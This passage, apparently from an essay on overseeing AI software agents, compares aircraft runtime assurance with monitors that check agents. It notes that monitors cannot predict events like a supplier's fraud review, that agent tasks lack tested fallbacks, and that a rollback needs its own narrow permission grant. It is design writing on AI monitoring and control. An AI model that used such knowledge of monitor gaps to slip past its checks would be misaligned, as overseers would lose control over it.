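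Software agents differ from aircraft in several ways that limit the comparison. Runtime assurance depends on prediction. A monitor can use physics to calculate how far a drone will travel during a turn, but no formula can show that a supplier will be under fraud review in three minutes. A software check can read the supplier's current status and react, but it has no early warning like the one a car gets from its stopping distance.

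Aircraft also have a small number of recovery manoeuvres, such as levelling the wings, that engineers can test thoroughly. An agent halfway through negotiating a contract has no equivalent. Somebody has to design a fallback for each kind of task, and there may not be one for a message that has already been sent.

Runtime assurance also protects safety, which is different from authority. A drone can fly safely over land where its owner has no permission to fly, and the monitor will intervene only if someone has entered that land as a boundary. A fallback also needs its own authority. If a monitor suspends an agent's whole grant in the middle of an update, the agent loses permission to undo the part it has finished. The principal could prevent this by issuing a separate, narrow grant for the fallback that stays valid when the main grant lapses and permits only restoring the previous version.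 The premises of that grant must be current too, starting with the premise that the previous version is still safe to run.
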